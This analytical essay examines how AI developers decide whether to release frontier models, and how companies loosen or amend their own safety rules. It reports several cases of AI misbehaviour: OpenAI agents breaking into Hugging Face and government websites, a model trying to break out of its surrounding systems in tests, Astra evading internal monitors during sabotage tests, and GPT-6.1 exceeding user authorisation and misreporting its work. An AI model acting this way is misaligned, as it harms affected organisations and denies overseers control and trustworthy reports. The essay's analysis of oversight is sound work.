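In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both the foundation's and the company's boards, but according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

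The appointment added a member who has spent years evaluating frontier models, but it gave the committee no new power. He can therefore question the tests themselves as well as management's summary of them. According to Jordan News, he has also said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director with that view is more likely than most to use a power that the committee may leave unused. He still has to persuade his colleagues, because a single member cannot stop a release under any public description of the committee's powers.

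As an observer, he can hear what the company's directors discuss without being responsible for its profits. This arrangement also appears to give the foundation two directors without a vote on the company's board, as OpenAI had promised the California Attorney General.

Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports criticism that AI companies recruit officials to influence regulation. In his government post, Christiano will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. His recusal addresses the most direct conflict of interest, but the government loses his experience in evaluating models.

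### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff report on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether to proceed. The officer's duties include approving training and deployment decisions, so on a natural reading either of the two can block a release. This gives the officer more power than OpenAI's advisory group, which has no vote. However, the first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are co-founders of the company. They had the standing to refuse the chief executive, but also large shareholdings that could lose value if a release were delayed.

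If the two officials decide to deploy a model, they must share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before release. The policy gives neither body a vote at this point, but the board can still overrule an executive, as any board can. The trust can influence a release only indirectly, through the directors it elects, and those directors owe duties to the company and do not take instructions from the trust.

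The trustees choose their own successors, so executives cannot pack the trust as easily as OpenAI's chief executive could pack the Safety Advisory Group. But when Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The founders can probably also block the seventh director on whom the trust's board majority depends. The trust might change who decides about the next model, but because replacing directors takes weeks or months, it is poorly placed to stop a release planned within days.

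Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in February 2026, so the division of powers may have shifted since.

Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal councils. The February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework named three, including an AGI Safety Council, as examples of bodies that would approve the response when a model neared a dangerous capability. A council of senior staff is less likely than a lone chief executive to be swayed by one person's impatience. But its members all work for Google, and the framework does not describe what happens if Google's executives disagree with them.

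At Meta, research and product teams assess the remaining risk, with other reviewers joining as needed. A leadership team then approves the release or asks for more work. xAI's 2025 framework assigns employees called "risk owners" to particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, but does not clearly identify who makes the final release decision. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, xAI's parent, so each company's head can also outvote shareholders who might want to restrain him.

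| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can stop or reverse the decision | What it undertakes to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Safety and Security Committee; the board | Test results, reasons for release and, above the High threshold, safeguards |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the trust only through directors it elects | Summaries of both reports |
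| Google DeepMind | Safety and research staff | Internal governance councils | Google's executives and Alphabet's board | Its framework; it aims to tell governments of serious unmitigated risks |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | The board, where Zuckerberg controls the votes | Its framework |
| xAI | Risk owners | Not clearly identified | SpaceX's board, under Musk's control | Its framework |

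California's Senate Bill 53 sets a common minimum for the last column by requiring large developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risk, but a company can summarise it accurately without mentioning that its own reviewers advised against the release.

### Bing, Altman and GPT-4o

Such a procedure failed in its earliest known test at OpenAI. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve new models before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine, which used an early form of GPT-4, on users in India without the board's prior approval.

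The public learned of this in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the New York Times. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that the test had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though it approved it afterward. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors had learned of the test only because an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting.

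OpenAI's partner Microsoft, not its chief executive, decided to skip the review. It is unclear who at OpenAI knew and when. The test seems to have been small, and its main harm was probably to the directors' trust in what executives told them. By Hagey's account, Altman also told the board that the joint safety board had approved three GPT-4 features, but when the director Helen Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that it had approved only one.

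That loss of trust led four of the six directors (Toner, D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) to vote to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to anyone who wanted to follow. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The dismissal also put in doubt an employee share sale valuing the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

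People still disagree about how far this was a dispute over safety. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner said two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Both accounts could be largely true, because directors who cannot rely on what they are told about safety reviews have a problem with both trust and oversight, even if no particular model worries them.

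Stopping one release for four weeks would be far less drastic than dismissing a popular chief executive, so the committee's veto may be easier to use. Its members may still hesitate, because most of the directors who last confronted management left the board soon afterward.

A month after the crisis, OpenAI published the beta version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework allowed OpenAI to release only models that scored "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and it gave the board a veto, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023).

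GPT-4o was an early test of these rules. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that staff had squeezed the new catastrophic-risk tests into about a week to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. Employees had received invitations to a launch party before the testing began. One source said the company had "basically failed at the process". OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

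OpenAI scored the model as medium risk, so the rules allowed the release. Nobody has produced a recommendation to delay it, so leadership may have had nothing to overrule. But a week of testing finds fewer problems than a month, and leadership limited what the reviewers could learn by setting the release date first. If the tests had missed a serious problem, the written recommendation would still have matched the decision to release.

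### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. The framework's rule to halt development until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards then applied. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), however, the company paused only the activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

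OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it formally rated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra on 3 September, at first limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

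OpenAI can make a fair case that it kept to its rule. The rule requires it to specify a standard but not to publish one, and the company listed stricter controls the day after its first warning. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had described two dangers that the safeguards had to cover: criminals using the model to attack well-defended systems, and the model taking harmful, unauthorised actions.

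Some results were also encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face attack, with the usual safeguards turned off, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

The case against OpenAI starts with its framework, whose illustrative list of safeguards covers only the lower, High standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but it did not publish an update in time. It also continued smaller-scale training during the weeks when it could not rule out the Critical rating, although its Frontier Governance Framework describes treating a model as having crossed the threshold in that situation. Because OpenAI has not published the Critical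 standard, outsiders cannot check whether 91.5% was good enough. The remaining 8.5% does not measure how many attacks would succeed, since other filters and monitors back up the model's own refusals, but OpenAI has not published a required figure for the whole system either.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), issued with Astra, acknowledged that the model was harder than Sol to monitor through its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

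On this evidence, OpenAI probably complied with the wording of its rule, and the episode mainly shows how weak that wording is. When the rule requires OpenAI to halt, OpenAI also writes the standard for ending the halt, and it can do so privately within days. In its three announcements about Astra, OpenAI did not name the person who approved the release, give the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or mention a review by the board's committee. Under the appendix, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated.

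Tighter security required substantial engineering work and caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber abilities would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A company defending its network against AI-assisted attacks might reasonably complain that the delay left it less safe.

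### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and a Muse model

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI withheld the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and accurately reporting the work it had done. Jain said GPT-6.1 gave up less easily than earlier models on difficult tasks, which developers want, but that a more persistent model may also push past limits it should respect.

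The public record does not show who made the decision. Jain, the head of safety systems, explained it but has no power to block a release under the 2025 appendix. Beaumont (2026) wrote in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, which suggests that leadership accepted their advice. If so, the procedure worked as its designers intended.

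The timing complicates that reading. The announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington, and about a week after OpenAI had halted the training of its most capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. The company had also just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Even an executive who cared only about reputation and sales would have had reason not to release a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions that week. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat the same advice in a quiet month with a rival about to launch.

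News organisations also disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont called it a delay, while KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* treated the release as cancelled. In November OpenAI itself listed GPT-6.1 among the models it holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards". The difference affects how much credit the company deserves, since a few weeks' delay is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a finished model. By comparison, Anthropic announced earlier in 2026 that it would not release Mythos to the public because the model was too good at finding software flaws, and then released a version several months later.

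OpenAI has not published how much holding back GPT-6.1 cost. The Wall Street Journal reported a revenue shortfall two months after OpenAI held the model back, but attributed much of it to the slow start of GPT-6.2. Customers who expected a better model in October may also have bought less or gone elsewhere, but public information isn't enough to separate that effect from the weaknesses of the later model.

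Even less is known about Meta's case. According to the news site ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse family over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, presumably to argue that companies can be trusted to hold back their own models when necessary. One delay, described by the person who controls the company, is weak evidence for that. The evidence would be stronger if Meta had also published the test results, the length of the delay and what its engineers changed before release.

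### Why the public record is skewed

Companies announce restraint themselves, usually soon after the decision. The Journal first reported that OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1, but the company confirmed it the same day and had a named official explain why. Two months later, it cited its September training pause as evidence that it would accept competitive losses for safety, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). By contrast, the public learned of the Bing test from a former employee roughly eighteen months after it happened, and Microsoft initially denied it, while the GPT-4o story relied on anonymous sources.

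The cases that become public are therefore a biased sample of the decisions that companies make. Suppose that safety staff at one developer recommend 100 costly delays, and the chief executive accepts 50 and rejects 50. The company announces 40 of the delays it accepted, and 5 of the rejections leak. An outsider would see 45 cases and calculate that 11% were overrides, when the true share is 50%.

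Public reports can also make overrides seem more common than they are. Most delays are probably minor, such as four extra days to repair a filter, and no company issues a press release about those. Journalists look for conflict, so they are more likely to report a rejected warning than an accepted one. If the public heard about 5 of 50 accepted delays and 40 of 50 rejections, the developer would appear to override its staff 89% of the time, when the actual rate was 50%.

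Since 2026, the first kind of error seems more likely for large decisions, because executives now benefit from advertising caution to governments and investors, while an employee who reveals an override still risks their career. But nobody outside the companies knows the two rates of disclosure, so nobody can correct the count. The few known cases from OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta show that reviews get skipped and that companies sometimes hold models back, but not how often either happens or which developer behaves best.

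Leaks and announcements also differ in quality. An announcement usually includes the company's reasons and its favourable test results, whereas a leak may come from someone who saw only part of the process, left on bad terms, or cannot release the documents that would confirm or refute the claim. In the GPT-4o case, outsiders would need each test's start and end dates and whatever the reviewers wrote at the time.

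KBC reported that Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 but wanted regulators to verify such judgements independently. OpenAI took a smaller step in that direction in November 2026, when it began what it calls embedded assessments. Staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work on its premises and evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the programme, which includes rules on discussions with employees, settling disputes and when the assessors may publish.

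Assessors working on site could notice a rejected recommendation that would otherwise stay secret, but they might miss others, depending on what they are allowed to see. To measure how often leadership overrules its reviewers, they would need the complete list of recommendations, including those about products that OpenAI considered minor, and permission to publish the total even if the company disliked it.

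## Changing the rule or the measurement instead of breaking it

Even a complete list of rejected recommendations would miss some overrides. If a company loosens a threshold before its reviewers apply it, the reviewers may have no reason to recommend a delay, and executives can follow both their advice and the framework. A company can produce the same result by amending the framework, invoking a clause about its competitors, or revising the test or estimate used to judge how dangerous a model is.

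### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. Under OpenAI's clause, section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework, the company must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

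These conditions are stricter than an unconditional right to match competitors. However, OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them, and the clause has no end date and does not require OpenAI to restore the old safeguards if the rival improves its own.

Whether a change meets the condition about overall risk also depends heavily on what attackers do. In the earlier worked example, the board's tolerance required filters that stop 99.5% of attempts. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 90%, and the developer relaxes its own to 91%. If attackers would use only the rival's model, the change adds no risk. If every group tries both models, and the filters fail independently, the share of groups that get help rises from about 10.5% to 18.1%. Expected attacks rise by 73%, although the developer is still more careful than its rival.

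OpenAI can also take rivals into account through the baseline risk that its Safety Advisory Group weighs under section 4.2. None of the conditions in section 4.3 applies to that judgement, so OpenAI could use its ordinary discretion under section 4.2 to make a relaxation that section 4.3 would require it to announce.

Other developers' clauses were looser. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. The highest risk level in Meta's 2025 framework covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a rival's release of an equally capable model could take Meta's model out of that level without any change to the framework.

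### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic's original commitment did not depend on its rivals. The first edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was meant to stop misuse and theft by non-state attackers.

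Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last edition of this kind. It described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below that threshold.

Anthropic had already loosened some details. The October 2024 entry in its public log of amendments (Anthropic, 2026) lists requirements that the company had missed in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the new edition extended the interval to six months. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish a required safety margin, and the new edition dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic considered the danger minimal in each case and thought the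 short interval had produced rushed tests. That may well be right, but a company that relaxes each rule it misses can improve its compliance record without changing its practices.

Version 2.2 narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, by excluding all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 that same month. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when no release depended on meeting the standard.

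In February 2026 Anthropic reported that another threshold was becoming hard to apply. It had determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but said that ruling this out with confidence now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy that set the threshold.

### Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

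Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm | A delay is mandatory only in two situations that depend on competitors |
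| A model could help experts make novel biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic expected to require ASL-4, which it had not yet defined | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
| A model could dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Security research, closer monitoring and published risk reports, with no guaranteed level of safety |
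| Rivals' risks play a major role in the case for going ahead | No special procedure in the main decision rules | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve |

The two mandatory delays apply to "highly capable" models, defined in version 3.0 as able to compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it must match or exceed their precautions. Neither duty clearly applies when Anthropic is unsure about its competitors.

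In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It must publish risk reports every three to six months explaining why it thinks its models' benefits justify their dangers. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. The policy gives the trust a direct veto that it lacked before (last row of the table), but does not specify who decides whether rivals' risks have played a "major role".

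Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic did not publish the board's vote or the trust's advice when it announced version 3.0.

Anthropic's main published argument was that total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

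Anthropic (2026) also described practical problems in its announcement. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly. A RAND report judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet it, but said this would have undermined the policy's intent. It was blunter with the press, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

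Critics replied that the commitment had been valuable because it was supposed to survive such pressures. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. In a second post, he said that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

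Anthropic announced the change openly, and there is no public evidence that a safety recommendation was pending at the time, so version 3.0 did not override a known decision. But most of Anthropic's reasons concerned competitors, politics and the difficulty of measurement, and did not show that the harm had become less likely. The company removed a rule that could have forced it to stop later, when it would have had more to lose by stopping.

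Anthropic then amended version 3.0 four times in under five months. Some changes added checks. Version 3.1 confirmed that the company could still pause when no rule required it, and version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, from July 2026 and apparently the latest, requires Anthropic to share fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, no longer with all staff who have regular clearance. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

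The definition of a highly capable model changed twice. Anthropic explained that if computing power and better algorithms normally make systems 9 times more powerful in a year, doubling the rate of progress means making them about 81 times more powerful in a year. Version 3.4 also addressed a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research while other factors slow it down. If progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without the tools, and the tools brought it back to normal, the model would not cross the threshold. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration. The change may be sound, but it also affects when outside review becomes compulsory, because that requirement applies to significantly redacted reports on highly capable models.

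### Two companies deciding whether to pause

Anthropic's argument about competitors is easiest to check with numbers. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have a model with faulty filters. Each can pause to repair the filters or release the model immediately. The market is worth 10 points, which they split equally if they make the same choice. If only one releases, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each company then subtracts the expected public harm from its share. That harm is 4 if one company releases and 5 if both do, because attackers need only one model and the second release adds little harm.

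| | Birch pauses | Birch releases |
|---|---|---|
| Alder pauses | Alder 5, Birch 5 | Alder −2, Birch 4 |
| Alder releases | Alder 4, Birch −2 | Alder 0, Birch 0 |

Alder should do what it expects Birch to do, because pausing gets it 5 rather than 4 if Birch pauses, and releasing gets it 0 rather than −2 if Birch releases. Two careful companies can therefore both pause or both release, depending on what each expects of the other. With these payoffs, Alder should pause only if it thinks Birch is more than two-thirds likely to pause.

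Suppose Birch is less careful and counts only half of the public harm. It gets 6 from releasing alone and 5 from pausing alongside Alder, so it releases regardless of what Alder does. If Alder paused alone, it would give up 3 points of the market and prevent only 1 point of harm. Anthropic described this situation in February.

Pausing alone makes sense under other assumptions. If a second release would add 4 points of harm instead of 1, perhaps because Alder's model is much more capable or the danger is that the model itself escapes control, Alder should pause whatever Birch does. It should also pause if most customers would wait, so that Alder lost only half a point of the market. Even in the original table, a public pause by Alder is worthwhile if the chance that Birch follows its example is above two-sevenths, or about 29%.

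Amodei relies on that last possibility in what he calls a "Race to the Top". His main evidence, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is recruitment. He writes that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

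The same essay announced that Anthropic was delaying on its own, nine months after it had stopped promising to do so. Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which would make six weeks a substantial sacrifice. Such a close race would also make the mandatory delay for a company with a clear lead unlikely to apply.

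*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. That suggests investors did not expect a large loss. But rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, so the rise may have reflected those instead. The delay also affected a model that Anthropic had not yet trained, so any lost sales would come later. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

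Other parts of the announcement fit the February argument better. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference roughly shows how much more caution the company will accept if its rivals have to do the same. In June, Anthropic had also called for a coordinated way to slow or pause development that developers could verify, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

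Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, applies the problem to countries. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

A promise that depends on a rival's behaviour can help with this problem. If Alder will pause only as long as Birch does, the less careful Birch can no longer get a payoff of 6 by releasing. Alder would soon release too, and Birch's payoff would fall to 2.5. Pausing together gives Birch 5, so it has a reason to pause. This works only if Alder can see what Birch has done and Birch believes Alder will respond.

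Without good information, the same kind of promise can weaken both companies' safeguards. Suppose Alder and Birch both have filters that stop 99.5% of attacks, and each has a clause like OpenAI's. Neither can see all of the other's monitoring, so each underestimates the other's filters by 3 percentage points. Alder believes Birch is at 96.5% and relaxes its own filters to 97%. Birch then believes Alder is at 94% and relaxes to 94.5%. Alder then believes Birch is at 91.5% and relaxes to 92%. At every step, each company believes it is the more careful of the two.

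A change in expectations alone can cause similar harm. Suppose Birch is careful. If a softer promise from Alder lowers Birch's estimate of the chance that Alder will pause from 80% to 60%, Birch's best choice changes from pausing to releasing. A duty that applies only when all competitors are careful is also fragile. If each of five rivals is independently 90% likely to take adequate precautions, the chance that all five do is 59%.

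### Lehman Brothers and JPMorgan

Banks have had numerical limits for much longer, and two official investigations describe in detail how managers got around them. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, went bankrupt in September 2008. Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, found in his 2010 report that Lehman raised its firm-wide risk limit three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4.0 billion. The limit was roughly how much the firm was prepared to lose in a year. Lehman was also exceeding narrower limits on how much it could concentrate in one business, by 70% in commercial property and 100% in loans to heavily indebted companies.

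A growing firm can have good reasons to raise its risk limits, but Lehman also left some of its largest risks out of its measurements. For part of 2007, it omitted a $2.3 billion commitment to the property company Archstone when calculating how much of its limit it had used. Its stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe downturn, excluded commercial property and private equity investments. Directors comparing the firm's risk with its limit therefore saw a higher limit and an incomplete measure of risk.

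JPMorgan got back under its risk limit in 2012 mainly by changing how it measured risk. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes the case. The bank used value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of trading days. In January 2012, trades by its Chief Investment Office pushed the whole bank over its $125 million value-at-risk limit for four days. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase to $140 million.

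Later that month, the office began using a new model. Its reported value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, and the breach disappeared without the traders selling anything. The traders then increased the portfolio from $51 billion in face value at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. In May, the bank found errors in the new model and went back to the old one, which almost doubled the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter, from $67 million to $129 million.

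The old model had faults, and some people at the bank sincerely believed it overstated the risk. But the office under pressure to reduce its reported risk had developed the replacement, which relied on spreadsheets and manual data entry. The bank also had other warnings, since the portfolio breached various risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, likewise changed the assumptions in its interest-rate model when the results exceeded its limits.

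Investigators could reconstruct these cases because the banks had dated limits and regular figures to compare against them. The AI frameworks described earlier mostly lack both. If Anthropic or OpenAI loosened its reading of "acceptable" or "sufficient" risk, an investigator might find no number that had changed.

### Making amendments harder to abuse

Anthropic already requires board approval of every amendment, which at least makes named people responsible for it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend changes to the framework, but the executives who decide on a release also have a large say over the rule that governs it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy shows the limits of board approval, because directors who worry about falling behind can approve a looser rule just as executives can. Anthropic could strengthen its procedure by requiring the trust's consent to any loosening,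 instead of just consultation. Trustees have no financial stake in the company, although they too might accept the argument about competitors.

A notice period would stop a company from rewriting a rule for a model that is about to fail it. Anthropic's policy allows changes to take effect on the day they are announced, as version 3.0 did. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and justify material changes within 30 days after making them. If looser rules took effect after 60 days, the amendment of 20 February in the invented case would have applied from 21 April, too late for the 1 March release. A company should still be able to tighten its rules at once. But a bad rule, such as a deadline that forces rushed testing, would stay in place for two more months. A developer could also amend the rule early, but it would have to do so before seeing the test results.

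Anthropic probably does best at publishing its reasons. It keeps old editions online, usually with the changes marked, and preserves the original wording of completed goals. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows a goal for finding ways around the company's own filters, set in February 2026 and due in January 2027, and records that the company completed it in October. Readers can therefore check the result against the original promise. Reasons are less useful against gradual drift, because ten small amendments can each look sensible. Reporting results under both the old and the new rule, as with a replaced test, would make the drift easier to see. At JPMorgan, this would have shown both $132 million and $66 million for the same portfolio, a difference that would have been hard to overlook.

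Outside reviewers help only if they examine the amendment itself. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the reviewer could correctly report full compliance with a rule the company had just weakened. It would be more useful to review whether the evidence about harm justified the change. The trust can request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports, but the policy gives it no similar power over amendments. Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block training or release when they consider the risk unacceptable, so a company could not avoid their decision by editing its own framework.

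The JPMorgan case also supports separating the people who set a limit from those who measure against it. At Anthropic, the two officials who propose changes to the policy also apply it to each model, and the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets it when it is unclear. At OpenAI, the group that approves the threat models also determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. Few people understand both the tests and the dangers well enough to do either job, so complete separation might leave the limits to directors who can't tell a good test from a bad one. A developer could start with a narrower rule that bars anyone responsible for a model's release date from proposing or approving changes to the test the model must pass.

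## Deciding in an emergency

Developers take weeks or months to amend a framework, but when a model does something dangerous during training, staff may have only minutes to act. A crisis decision procedure is a set of rules, agreed in advance, on what counts as an emergency, who may stop work and who may restart it. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work in 2026 after their models got into other organisations' systems. The dates of those decisions indicate fairly well which rules the companies already had and which they improvised.

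### The parts of a procedure

Before an emergency, a company needs to settle five points:

- the trigger, an event that a monitor or a tired engineer can recognise without a debate, such as a model in training contacting any system outside the company;
- the stop authority, a person on duty who may halt the work at once without asking anyone;
- the deadlines, in hours or days from detection, for telling the board, the organisations affected and the public;
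- the restart evidence, meaning the tests that the repaired system must pass before work resumes;
- the restart authority, the person who decides that the evidence is good enough.

Suppose a monitor at the hypothetical developer reports at 2 a.m. on a Sunday that a model in training has contacted an outside server. The engineer on duty has full authority to stop the run and does so at 2:05. At 6 a.m. the vice president responsible for the run, who has the most to lose from a delay, reads the logs, decides that the contact did no harm and restarts the run. This is an override, but a search for rejected recommendations would miss it because nobody had to write a recommendation.

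The restart rule also affects whether anyone stops work. Suppose an idle run costs $2 million a day, 1 alert in 20 is real, and a real escape would do $100 million of damage if the run continued. Each stop then prevents $5 million of expected damage, which equals the cost of two and a half idle days. Stopping is worthwhile if staff can clear a false alarm in two hours, at a cost of about $170,000, but if every restart needs a two-week review, the stop costs $28 million and an engineer who weighed the costs would let the run continue.

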